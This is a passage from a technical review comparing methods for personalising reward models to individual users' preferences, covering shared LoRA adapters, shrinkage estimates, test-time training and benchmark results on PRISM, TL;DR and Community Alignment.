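One way to reduce the amount each user's pairs have to determine is to share part of the adapter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, use one B for everybody and a separate A for each user:

W_u = W + (α/r)BA_u

The shared B sets the r directions in which the correction can change a matrix's output, and the user's A_u determines which features of a response cause a change in each direction.

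Sharing B saves less storage than one might expect. Liu and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on two matrices in each layer of Llama-3 8B, with about 13.6 million numbers per adapter. The table shows the storage that 1,500 users, the number of participants in PRISM, would need at two bytes per number. It excludes the base model and the scoring directions, which users share.

| Design | Numbers stored | Size |
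|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everybody | 13.6 million | 27 MB |
| One adapter for each of two groups | 27 million | 55 MB |
| One adapter per user | 20.4 billion | 41 GB |
| Shared B, one A per user | 12.6 billion | 25 GB |
| 32 user weights each | 48,000 | 0.1 MB |

The effect on the number of pairs is similar. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the number needed from each user to reach a given error grows roughly in proportion to

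r × (rows of W / number of users + columns of W)

The first term is the data needed to learn B, which is split between users, and the second is the data needed to learn A_u, which must come from each user individually. Separate adapters would need r × (rows + columns). For a square matrix, sharing B among five users reduces the requirement to 60%, and sharing it among more users can't reduce it below half. With user weights, the second term is only r, because each user has just r numbers to fit, and this is the main reason user weights suit short histories better. The formula leaves out the error that more pairs can't remove if users' tastes do not fit the shared B.

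Liu and colleagues tested the method on the five busiest Reddit TL;DR annotators, with 5,373 training pairs from each. With Llama-3 8B, its best version predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The test had 6,190 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the method, and a different one scored highest on each model, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best version after seeing the results.

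The shared versions also did better than fully separate adapters for most of the annotators, even with more than 5,000 pairs per person, so separate adapters are unlikely to do better with only 10 pairs. The two best versions first trained on everybody's pairs, one for two of the three passes over the data and the other for about a third of a pass, and then gave each annotator a separate A.

The evidence on which half to share is mixed. Earlier studies compared separately trained adapters and found that their A matrices were more alike than their B matrices, which suggests sharing A. But Liu and colleagues found that sharing B was more accurate for all five annotators, on both models. Similarity between the separate matrices may be a poor guide, because doubling A and halving B changes both matrices but leaves the correction the same. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* avoids this problem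 by comparing users' adapters by the scaled product of A and B.

The method in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, described earlier, goes further and shares both matrices. It trains them jointly with the component that adjusts them to each user.

### Shrinking a user's estimate towards the average

Training on everybody's pairs first and on one user's pairs briefly afterwards keeps the user's model close to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and *PEBS* does it with an explicit formula. It leaves the shared reward model as it is and estimates two numbers per person, which convert the model's score into that person's rating on PRISM's 100-point scale:

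rating = slope × score + offset

The slope captures how strongly a participant's ratings respond to differences in the model's score, and the offset captures how generous the participant is overall. An ordinary regression on the participant's ratings gives a first estimate of each, which *PEBS* then blends with the population's value:

final estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population value

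ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's own estimate. When the person has given few ratings, V is large, so ω is small and the population's value gets most of the weight. As the person gives more ratings, V shrinks and ω approaches 1.

For the offset on PRISM, τ² is about 116 and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. With 5 ratings, ω is 116/(116 + 110), or about 0.51, so if someone appears to score 20 points higher than average, *PEBS* uses an offset of about 10 points. With 20 ratings, ω is 0.81 and the offset is about 16 points.

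Shrinkage suits short histories because a few ratings are weak evidence that a person is unusual. In *PEBS*, individual estimates without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to predict ratings as well as the population's values did. With shrinkage, they predicted better than the population's values from 5 ratings onwards, but worse at around 3. The formula should never do worse on average than the population's values if τ² and V are correct, so the problem at 3 ratings is presumably that V is hard to estimate from so little data.

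Across all of PRISM, the typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points with the population's values to 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the reduction came from the offset. Shrinking it alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for shrinking the slope alone.

None of this affects pairwise accuracy. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference between a user's predicted ratings is

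slope × (score of first − score of second)

The offset cancels out of the difference between two responses' scores, and a positive slope changes the size of that difference but not its sign, so the same response still ranks first. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and only one of the 1,394 participants had one after shrinkage. As expected, pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with and without the personal estimates.

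The slope can still change how confident a prediction is. The average loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the loss on the typical pair hardly changed, and a minority of participants accounted for the improvement. It must come from their slopes, because offsets cancel within a pair, although *PEBS* describes these participants as people with unusual offsets.

*PEBS* also reports training a new model on the same pairs, relabelled according to the corrected scores. This raised pairwise accuracy on people outside the training data by 8.8 points with one model and 12.9 with another. The personal corrections probably don't explain the gain, because they almost never change which response in a pair scores higher, so relabelling with the uncorrected scores would have given nearly the same labels. The gain may come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with the reward model's more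 consistent labels.

Shrinkage could improve accuracy if a developer applied it to numbers that affect the ranking, such as user weights. A new user's weights would start at the population average and move away from it as that user's history grew. Each weight could move by a different amount, so the order of two responses could change.

### Updating a model without backpropagation

Wang and colleagues, who tested what happens when the labels in a user's history are reversed, designed their own method to adapt a model to a user much more cheaply than fine-tuning does. In preference-aligned test-time training, each past pair changes a few of the model's weight matrices by a simple formula:

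new W = W + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)

Here k is the list of activations (intermediate results) that enters the matrix W at the last token of a response. The list v is derived from the weights of the scoring head, so adding it to W's output should raise the score. The constant η sets the step size. Multiplying v, as a column, by the difference in activations, as a row, gives a correction with the same dimensions as W.

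Suppose the activations for one past pair were (2, 0) for the chosen response and (1, 1) for the rejected one, a difference of (1, −1). Two new responses have activations of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying each by the difference, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 2 for the first and −1 for the second, so the correction raises the first response's score and lowers the second's. In general, the correction favors new responses that resemble the chosen response more than the rejected one.

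The corrections from several pairs add up. Their sum is still one column, v, multiplied by one row, so it is a rank-1 adapter. It has the same structure as Liu and colleagues' method, with v as the shared B and the sum of the differences as the user's own A, but the system finds A by addition instead of training. This is faster than fine-tuning because the system only needs to run the past responses through the model once.

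Pairs can be combined by addition because each has the same influence, however well the model already predicts it. In ordinary training, the factor (1 − p) makes the steps smaller as predictions improve. Without this factor, 20 nearly identical pairs change the model 20 times as much as one. The simplified in-context model that Sun and colleagues analysed also depends on a sum of past differences, and its estimates of the relative strength of a user's preferences were wrong. Preference-aligned test-time training may have the same weakness, although the rest of the model could learn to compensate for it.

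The model first needs ordinary training on many examples from other users or from the same users' earlier choices. For each example, the system applies the formula to four past pairs, predicts a new choice, and uses backpropagation to adjust the shared parameters so that the correction improves the prediction. The formula needs to use preferences. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an update designed for predicting the next word, accuracy on their simulated two-user dataset fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. Also keeping the past pairs in the prompt made almost no difference, so the correction seems to retain what the model can use from them.

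Reversing all the labels in the history reverses the correction exactly, but it doesn't always reverse the prediction. Suppose the model scores one response 1 point higher than another before adaptation, and the history adds 0.5 to that lead. With the labels reversed, the lead falls from 1.5 points to 0.5, and the prediction stays the same. This may partly explain why 22% of correct predictions did not change in Wang and colleagues' test, even though the method makes full use of the labels.

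## Side-by-side comparisons under controlled conditions

The accuracies quoted so far come from different datasets, models and lengths of history, so they don't show which method predicts best. Finding out requires running several methods on the same data, which four studies have done. Nearly all their users are simulated, which let the researchers control how much users disagreed and how many choices each one made.

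### Eight predictors on LLaMA-2-7B

Dong and colleagues compared eight predictors on PersonalLLM, P-SOUPS and Reddit TL;DR. Of the three datasets, only Reddit TL;DR contains real people's choices. They built their reward models on LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. One approach trained a separate reward model on each user's pairs. According to the paper's appendix, these models and the shared model all used LoRA at rank 16, so each user's separate model was a private adapter.

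The table gives accuracy with the smallest and largest amounts of training data. It leaves out the eighth predictor, an existing reward model with no further training.

| Method | PersonalLLM, 1,000 samples | PersonalLLM, 100,000 | TL;DR, 1,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | P-SOUPS, 1,000 | P-SOUPS, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 68% | 74% | 59% | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| Shared model with a user label in the prompt | 71% | 72% | 59% | 61% | 51% | 50% |
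| One adapter per user | 74% | 86% | 56% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| Learned user embedding (Li and colleagues) | 74% | 88% | 57% | 68% | 55% | 86% |
| Inferred latent variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 68% | 74% | 60% | 64% | 57% | 62% |
| Group preference optimization | 72% | 81% | 50% | 59% | 49% | 51% |
| Three similar past pairs in the prompt | 50% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 48% |

With all the data, the learned user embedding did best on every dataset. It beat private adapters by 6 points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR and by 2 on PersonalLLM. Dong and colleagues call the private adapters a strong baseline. They were strong on simulated users, but on TL;DR they scored 2 points below the shared model. The existing reward model scored 65% on TL;DR without any training on these annotators, and only the learned embedding beat it, by 3 points. The paper gives no margins of error, and Eldagla and colleagues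 found that random starting values alone can move accuracy that much.

The ranking changes with less data. With 1,000 samples from P-SOUPS, private adapters scored 74% and the joint model with learned embeddings scored 55%. Each adapter had to learn only one simple, perfectly consistent taste, while the joint model had to learn from users who contradicted each other and work out which embedding went with which taste. With 10,000 samples, the joint model led the adapters 83% to 79%. Neither result applies to short histories. Even if the six P-SOUPS users shared the 1,000 samples, each supplied about 170, more than ten times the 5 to 15 pairs common in practice.

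Surprisingly, a user label in the prompt did no better than the shared model on P-SOUPS, even though it identifies the user as well as a learned embedding does. Perhaps the model never learned to connect a few ordinary tokens at the start of a long text with the user's preferences, whereas training adjusts an embedding directly.

Putting past pairs in the prompt gave chance accuracy in every case. Dong and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model is too weak to pick up a user's taste this way. But the TL;DR annotators mostly agree, so a model that could recognise the better summary would have scored well above 50% without knowing anything about the user. The method may have failed more because LLaMA-2 is bad at comparing two responses than because of a problem with learning from examples.

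Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on new users, on PersonalLLM only, with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. Group preference optimization, in which a small network reads embeddings of the user's past pairs, predicted 83% of choices with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, which matched private adapters trained on the full dataset. The shared model scored 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's pairs lowered its accuracy slightly, to between 71% and 73%.

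Group preference optimization gave the study's best result for short histories, but that result may not carry over to other data. Its accuracy stayed at chance on P-SOUPS and was lower than the shared model's on TL;DR. It also did better on new PersonalLLM users than on the ones in its training data (81% at best), and the paper does not explain why.

### Ten choices from users with artificial tastes

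Barreto and colleagues gave each method ten choices from each of 500 unseen users, simulated as described earlier to like or dislike 13 measurable features of a response. For this test, each user had a 70% chance of liking each feature, so a shared model could learn the majority taste.

The reward-feature model, which fits 32 weights per user, predicted 70.5% of choices, compared with 62.6% for the shared model. Another method trained a small three-layer network together with the new users' weights. It scored 55.4% with ten choices per user and 57.1% with 100, both worse than the shared model, which ignores the users' choices.

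Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored about 50% when each had the same ten choices in its prompt. Both are 2024 models, and the test put them at a disadvantage in two other ways.

The simulated users had tastes unlike people's. One might prefer responses with more adverbs, shorter words and fewer vowels, so a language model's knowledge of people is little help in guessing the combination. The reward-feature model had trained on the choices of 60 users with tastes of the same kind, so it had already learned which features could matter.

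The prompt was also badly suited to the task. It told the model to act as "an impartial judge" and to be as objective as possible. It presented the ten choices as examples to help the model understand the task but didn't say that one person had made them or that the model should predict that person's next choice. A model that followed these instructions would have given its own opinion.

Barreto and colleagues suspected that this was happening and tested the models on a simulated user who always prefers the response GPT-4 rates as more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. The test set has 985 pairs, so the standard error is about 1.5 points and differences this small could be due to chance. The models could predict a preference close to their own judgement, but the examples did not measurably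 improve their predictions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models or a better prompt. The closest test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), scored three models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 2,830 pairs of responses to questions from different people. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered what the person had wanted to know and another that deliberately avoided it. Without any information about the person, Gemini 3 Flash picked the response that covered what they wanted in 72% to 76% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 in 65% to 71%, depending on the subject.

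These scores are mostly not evidence of personalisation, since the models had no history to learn from. Human checkers rated the avoiding responses about half a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and this difference in quality probably made the intended ones easier to spot. When Ma and colleagues also put ten of the person's past questions in the prompts of reward models, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often passed its original level, when a separately trained model first turned those questions into a list of things the person probably wanted. But the prompts contained past questions rather than past choices, so it is still unknown how well a current model would do on Barreto and colleagues' test.

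### Four past pairs and small models

Wang and colleagues compared their preference-aligned test-time training with eight other methods, using only four past pairs per prediction. They ran every method on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the main methods' results with Qwen.

| Method | Two-user UF-P | Four-user UF-P | PersonalLLM |
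|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| In-context learning | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Written summary of the user (PLUS) | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Group preference optimization | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| Inferred latent variable | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Preference-aligned test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

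The two methods that update the model's parameters on the past pairs did much better than the rest on two of the three datasets. On four-user UF-P, Meta Reward Modeling scored slightly below in-context learning with Qwen but 2 points above it with Llama. Test-time training scored highest in all six combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best method by 2.3 to 5.9 points.

When Wang and colleagues made the method update and apply the changes at every token, instead of only at the last token of each response, its accuracy on two-user UF-P fell from 75.4% to 59.5%.

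The history in this test was unusually easy to use. Training and testing drew on the same pool of 100 past pairs. In the two-user dataset, each pair appeared in a training history about 300 times per pass over the data, so the model had many chances to learn what each choice revealed about the user. A single past pair should also be enough to distinguish two users with such opposed preferences. A real user's history, by contrast, consists mostly of questions that were not in the model's training data.

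### Many-shot prompts against adapters

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of prompting, adapters and user weights, using two groups of users simulated by GPT-4o. In the DnD dataset, ten fantasy characters each choose one of three actions in each of 129 situations. In ELIP, eight users with different tastes in expertise, detail and tone each choose one of four answers to each of 100 questions. Each method had 64 past choices per character in DnD and 50 per user in ELIP, so this is a many-shot test.

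The paper's own method, FaRM, represents each user by weights on named features. GPT-4o reads the questions and responses, but not the users' choices, and proposes 20 features, such as humour. A small language model rates every response on each feature, and FaRM fits 20 weights to each user's choices. The table shows test accuracy with Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Method | DnD (guessing gives 33%) | ELIP (guessing gives 25%) |
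|---|---|---|
| All past choices in the prompt | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, with a description of the user written first | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| One LoRA reward model per user | 60.2% | 71.4% |
| One fully fine-tuned reward model per user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| 20 user weights (FaRM) | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The prompted models had trouble even with choices already in the prompt. Thonet and colleagues put the full training set in the prompt and measured accuracy on that same set. Phi-4-Mini scored 83% on DnD and 50% on ELIP, although it presumably only had to look up the answers. Thonet and colleagues think answering with an option's number is an unnatural task for a language model. Whatever the reason, a model that can't reliably find a recorded choice in its prompt is unlikely to infer a user's taste from 50 such choices. This test therefore doesn't show how a stronger model would use a long history.

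LoRA reduced overfitting but didn't improve predictions. On DnD, full fine-tuning reached 96% accuracy on the training choices and LoRA 73%, yet LoRA was nearly 4 points less accurate on new situations. On ELIP the two were about equal. FaRM beat full fine-tuning with 8, 16 or 32 past choices. The study has no shared reward model, so some of every method's accuracy may come from predicting options that most simulated users liked.

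### Time per prediction

Wang and colleagues timed three ways of adapting to a user. Test-time training took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds for a batch of 32 predictions. In-context learning, which keeps the past pairs in the prompt, took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. Fine-tuning the model on the user's four pairs for three training steps took 6 to 10 times as long.

The reported times overstate how long fine-tuning would take in a product, because Wang and colleagues reset the model and fine-tuned it again before every prediction, even when consecutive predictions were for the same user. A product could fine-tune once, store the user's adapter and reuse it until the user's history changed. They also timed fine-tuning without reporting its accuracy, so the test does not show whether the extra time makes predictions more accurate.

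Fitting user weights is much faster than full fine-tuning. Thonet and colleagues fitted the weights of all eight ELIP users in about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while full fine-tuning for the same users took about 50 minutes on an A100, a powerful AI chip. But FaRM has to run a language model 20 times to score each new response, once for each feature. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues produces all its features in one run.

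### What decides the ranking

| Test | Past choices per user | Shared model | Choices in the prompt | Model fine-tuned per user | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | Thousands | 49% | 48% | 80% | Learned user embedding, 86% |
| Dong and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Thousands | 74% | 51% | 86% | Learned user embedding, 88% |
| Dong and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | Thousands | 64% | 49% | 62% | Learned user embedding, 68% |
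| Dong and colleagues, new PersonalLLM users | 30 | 74% | Not tested | 71% | Group preference optimization, 83% |
| Barreto and colleagues, 13 artificial features | 10 | 63% | About 50% | Not tested | User weights, 70% |
| Wang and colleagues, two-user UF-P | 4 | 50% | 53% | Timed only | Test-time training, 75% |
| Wang and colleagues, four-user UF-P | 4 | 58% | 60% | Timed only | Test-time training, 64% |
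| Wang and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 4 | 49% | 51% | Timed only | Test-time training, 61% |
| Thonet and colleagues, DnD | 64 | Not tested | 46% | 64% | User weights, 69% |
| Thonet and colleagues, ELIP | 50 | Not tested | 38% | 72% | User weights, 75% |

How much personalisation can help depends most on how much users disagree. In Dong and colleagues' study, the best method beat the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit TL;DR, in line with how far each dataset's users depart from the majority. Disagreement can also differ between versions of the same dataset. The shared model scored 74% on Dong and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM and 49% on Wang and colleagues', so the users in the second version must have been far more divided. Group preference optimization scored 83% on new users in the first version and 50% in the second. The shorter history and smaller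 model in the second may explain part of that drop, but the method also stayed at chance on P-SOUPS with plenty of data, so it may work poorly when users' preferences are opposed.

How many parameters a method can usefully fit per user depends mostly on how many of that user's choices are recorded. Private adapters did well with thousands of choices. They still worked with 50 to 64, but fitting 20 weights per user worked better. In Dong and colleagues' test, fine-tuning a shared model on 30 to 300 of a new user's pairs didn't help. With ten or fewer choices, methods that had learned from other users how tastes can differ worked best.

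The evidence on model size is thin. Test-time training did about as well with 0.5 billion parameters as with 1 billion, and in *PEBS*, increasing a shared reward model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters improved it by only about 3 points. In Ma and colleagues' test, a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse on all three subjects than the same developer's 7-billion version. Size may matter more for in-context learning, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, by far the largest models in any of these comparisons of methods, scored no better than LLaMA-2.

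Training a model to adapt seems to matter more, since every prompted model without such training finished last in its comparison. But training is not enough. Wang and colleagues trained their in-context models on exactly this task and gained only 2 to 6 points over the shared model. None of the four studies trained a large language model to learn from a user's past choices, which might be the strongest version of the approach.

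Who runs the comparison also matters. Barreto, Wang and Thonet and their colleagues each found that their own method was the most accurate, and developers usually know best how to tune their own method. Results for Poddar and colleagues' latent-variable method show how large this effect could be. Poddar and colleagues found that it beat a shared model by 29 points on two-user UF-P and by 8 points on the four-user version, where they used a smaller model than either of Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues found almost no gain on either version. Dong and colleagues, who were not testing a method of their own, found a 13-point gain on P-SOUPS and none on the other two datasets.

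## Results on real people's choices

On real people's choices, the reported gains of personalised methods over a shared reward model are mostly below 3 points, whereas the best method gained as much as 37 points on simulated users. Researchers disagree about whether the gains on real choices come from information about the individual user. *P-GenRM* reports that a user's history makes predictions more accurate, as do Cai and colleagues, but Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit once a model had learned what the people in a dataset have in common.

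Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. On PRISM, where guessing gives 50%, off-the-shelf reward models score about 60%. Shared reward models trained on PRISM choices score about 63% to 64% in five studies, including *PEBS*. A personalised model that scores 65% is therefore about 5 points better than an off-the-shelf model, but about 1 to 2 points better than a shared model trained on PRISM.

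### Gains on PersonalRewardBench

The table shows the main results of Ryan and colleagues with Llama-3.3-70B, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no history | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| Prompted model with the user's past pairs, chosen by SynthesizeMe | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Group preference optimization | 58.1% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 1.2 |
| Shared fine-tuned reward model | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 63.5% ± 1.7 |
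| The same, with SynthesizeMe personas | 72.2% ± 5.3 | 64.0% ± 1.7 |

Past pairs raised the prompted model's score by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. But the shared reward model, which uses no information about the user, beat every prompted model and every earlier personalised method in the test. Adding personas to the shared model made little difference. The team tried this with three model sizes on two datasets, with and without example pairs. The better of these two versions beat the plain shared model in three of the six cases, by at most 1.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. The team recommends SynthesizeMe mainly for prompted models.

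*P-GenRM*, which reasons in text from three of the user's past pairs, has the largest gains over a shared model on this benchmark. The margins here are standard errors over five runs, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model, 8B | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 63.3% ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 72.7% ± 1.9 | 65.3% ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, 8B, averaging 24 scores | 75.9% ± 1.7 | 68.1% ± 0.7 |
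| Shared reward model, 70B | 71.1% ± 1.7 | 63.4% ± 0.8 |
| P-GenRM, 70B | 73.4% ± 1.7 | 66.2% ± 0.8 |

On PRISM, a single prediction gains 2.1 points with the smaller model and 2.8 with the larger one, both about two and a half standard errors. The gains on Chatbot Arena are less certain because that part of the benchmark is small. Averaging 24 scores, 16 for the user and 8 for similar users, adds almost 3 more points on PRISM, but this was the best of nine averaging setups. Another setup, which differed only in using 16 similar users, scored just 64.6%. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that the best result is partly due to luck.

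One result suggests that P-GenRM uses information specific to the user. Its accuracy on PRISM was 57.7% when it scored responses only as it would for eight similar users, almost 8 points lower than with the user's own history. This test resembles the control in which another user's model makes the predictions. Some of the gap may reflect the topic rather than the user's taste, since a PRISM participant's past pairs often come from the same conversation. The paper has no test of the fully trained model without any history, which would show more directly how much the history contributes.

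### Gains from Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM without PersonalRewardBench's filters, and on Reddit TL;DR. The table shows accuracy on unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits. The TL;DR columns differ in how many training pairs each seen user contributed.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs | TL;DR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
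| Shared reward model trained on the dataset | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The last row uses newer embeddings than most of the competing methods, so it is not a fair comparison with the shared model. The newer embeddings are better for everyone, and the off-the-shelf model that supplies them beats its predecessor by 0.6 points on PRISM and 1.9 on TL;DR. Yet the paper's headline improvements and significance tests are for the last row. With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling beats the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 on TL;DR. Each method's results vary between splits by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

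The other personalised methods did worse. On unseen PRISM users, five of them scored between 61.4% and 64.5%, and only a fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe beat the shared model, by 0.3 points. None of the methods did much better on seen users than on unseen ones. Cai and colleagues conclude that it is hard to learn much about a person's preferences from so little data with existing methods.

Their own method may not be an exception, since some of its 0.7 points may come from a better starting point for everybody.

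### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues designed a method that measures the personal contribution directly. Reward Basis Decomposition uses the same scoring formula as other methods with user weights, but splits each user's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δ_u, is how user u differs from it. Training fits both parts and the scoring directions together, with a separate penalty on the size of each part. Weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe. After training, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and check whether accuracy falls.

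The two users from the earlier example had weights of (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 2) on length and personal details. If w̄ is their average, (0.75, 0.75), their personal parts δ_u are (0.25, −1.25) and (−0.25, 1.25). The population part alone gives responses A and B the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of A for both users. With the personal parts added, the prediction is 82% for one user and 18% for the other. Removing δ_u would make predictions much less accurate in a population like this.

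Removing the personal part of the model did not reduce accuracy on real choices. The team fitted the model to 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. Including the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. Removing the penalty on the personal part did not improve accuracy, so the penalty was not suppressing a useful signal.

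The population part did raise accuracy over the off-the-shelf reward model on one split, from 59.0% to 63.3% on PRISM and from 63.6% to 70.5% on Community Alignment. The Community Alignment gain is probably unusually large, because the method beat the off-the-shelf model there by only 3.0 points across five runs of the main experiment.

The team corrected the fault in LoRe's data preparation before running it, and LoRe scored 3.2 points below the off-the-shelf model on the same data. It correctly predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the test choices, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. Personal weights can therefore make predictions worse if a model uses them to memorise a user's past choices.

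The team also tested the model on unseen users. They trained it on 140 annotators, froze the directions and the population part, and fitted only δ_u for 60 new annotators.

| Past pairs from each new user | Population part only | With a fitted personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

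Adaptation never beat the population part, which was 2.9 points better than the off-the-shelf model on these new users. The losses with 5 and 10 pairs suggest that the method gave short histories too much weight. A stronger penalty for shorter histories, like the shrinkage in *PEBS*, would probably have reduced these losses, but it would not by itself have produced gains with 50 pairs.

### Could the method have missed real preferences?

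Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in PRISM's data to check that their method could find them. They tried three directions in the 4,096-dimensional space that represents responses (a random one, one for confidence and one for fluency), each at two strengths. The method assigned at least 98% of users to the right group in all six tests.

Even the weaker planted preference was very strong, at half the size of the typical total difference between two responses. A randomly chosen direction among 4,096 would normally account for about 1/64 of that difference, so the planted preference was about 32 times as large. The team tested nothing between this strength and no planted preference, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak preferences.

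The team acknowledges this and other limits. They used a single backbone, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, and PRISM histories are short. The method can also represent preferences only as directions in the backbone's embeddings. It could miss a preference that depends on the situation in a complicated way, like that of the annotator who wanted numbered steps in a recipe but prose in advice about cramming. P-GenRM might be able to represent such a preference because it writes new criteria for each question. Barreto and colleagues' warning about features learned without distinguishing users may also apply, since the backbone is a shared reward model.

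The negative result therefore doesn't rule out a small gain from personalization that another kind of model could find. But it suggests that methods based on user weights capture little about individuals on these datasets.

### Filtered and unfiltered pairs

PersonalRewardBench's filters probably make prompted language models look worse than they are. With Llama-3.1-8B, SynthesizeMe prompts scored at most 55.2% on the benchmark's PRISM pairs in Ryan and colleagues' test, but 63.7% on unfiltered PRISM pairs in Cai and colleagues' test. A shared fine-tuned reward model scored about 64% in both tests. The studies also split the data and average the results differently, but these differences would presumably have affected the shared model too.

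The 5-point gain from adding past pairs to a prompt is therefore measured against an artificially low baseline. On unfiltered pairs, a prompted model without history would probably do much better, and it is unclear how much the history would add.

Filtering could also make personalisation look more valuable, because it removes pairs with an obvious answer, where personalisation can't help. This may be one reason why P-GenRM's gain over a shared model on PRISM is about three times that of Meta Reward Modeling. But filtering can't explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no gain on Community Alignment, where the responses are deliberately diverse.

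### Fitting the dataset or the person

A shared reward model trained on the dataset scores 4 to 5 points higher than an off-the-shelf one on PRISM and about 5 points higher on Reddit TL;DR. A personalised method also gets most of this improvement, because it trains on the same choices.

Eldagla and colleagues also divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a separate population part to each. The part fitted to the first half predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the part fitted to the second half predicted 67.2%. Data from other annotators in the same dataset was therefore about as useful for predicting the group's choices as the group's own data.

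The population part learned from PRISM, however, predicted only 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, 3.8 points worse than the off-the-shelf model. Much of what it had learned must be specific to PRISM's prompts, responses and participants. A preference for longer answers does not explain the result on Community Alignment, since always predicting the response with more words would have been right only 50.8% of the time.

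If a personalised model beats an off-the-shelf one, a company may therefore get the same benefit more simply by training a shared model on its own users' choices.

### Too little data or too weak a signal

Longer histories might reveal preferences that 10 or 20 pairs cannot, but the evidence is mixed. Cai and colleagues found slightly larger gains on Reddit TL;DR, where new users supplied 50 pairs, than on PRISM. Dong and colleagues' best method beat a shared model on TL;DR by 4 points with thousands of choices per annotator, but they gave no margin of error.

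On Community Alignment, by contrast, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. Each choice produces three pairs, so an annotator with 225 pairs made only about 75 choices, and setting aside 40% of the data left about 45 for training. That should still be enough to find a strong preference that shows up in most pairs.

Weak preferences take many more choices to detect. If a user's personal taste decides only 4% of choices, and the other 96% are no different from anyone else's, 45 choices would contain only about two that reveal the taste. That is little evidence even for a researcher who knows what to look for, and a method that also has to discover the taste would have little chance. It is therefore hard to separate short histories from weak preferences as explanations, and the best test would be to collect several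 hundred varied choices from each of many people.

### How consistently people choose

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict their choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether people have stable preferences before modelling them. They found that some PRISM participants gave the same response very different scores. One participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second.

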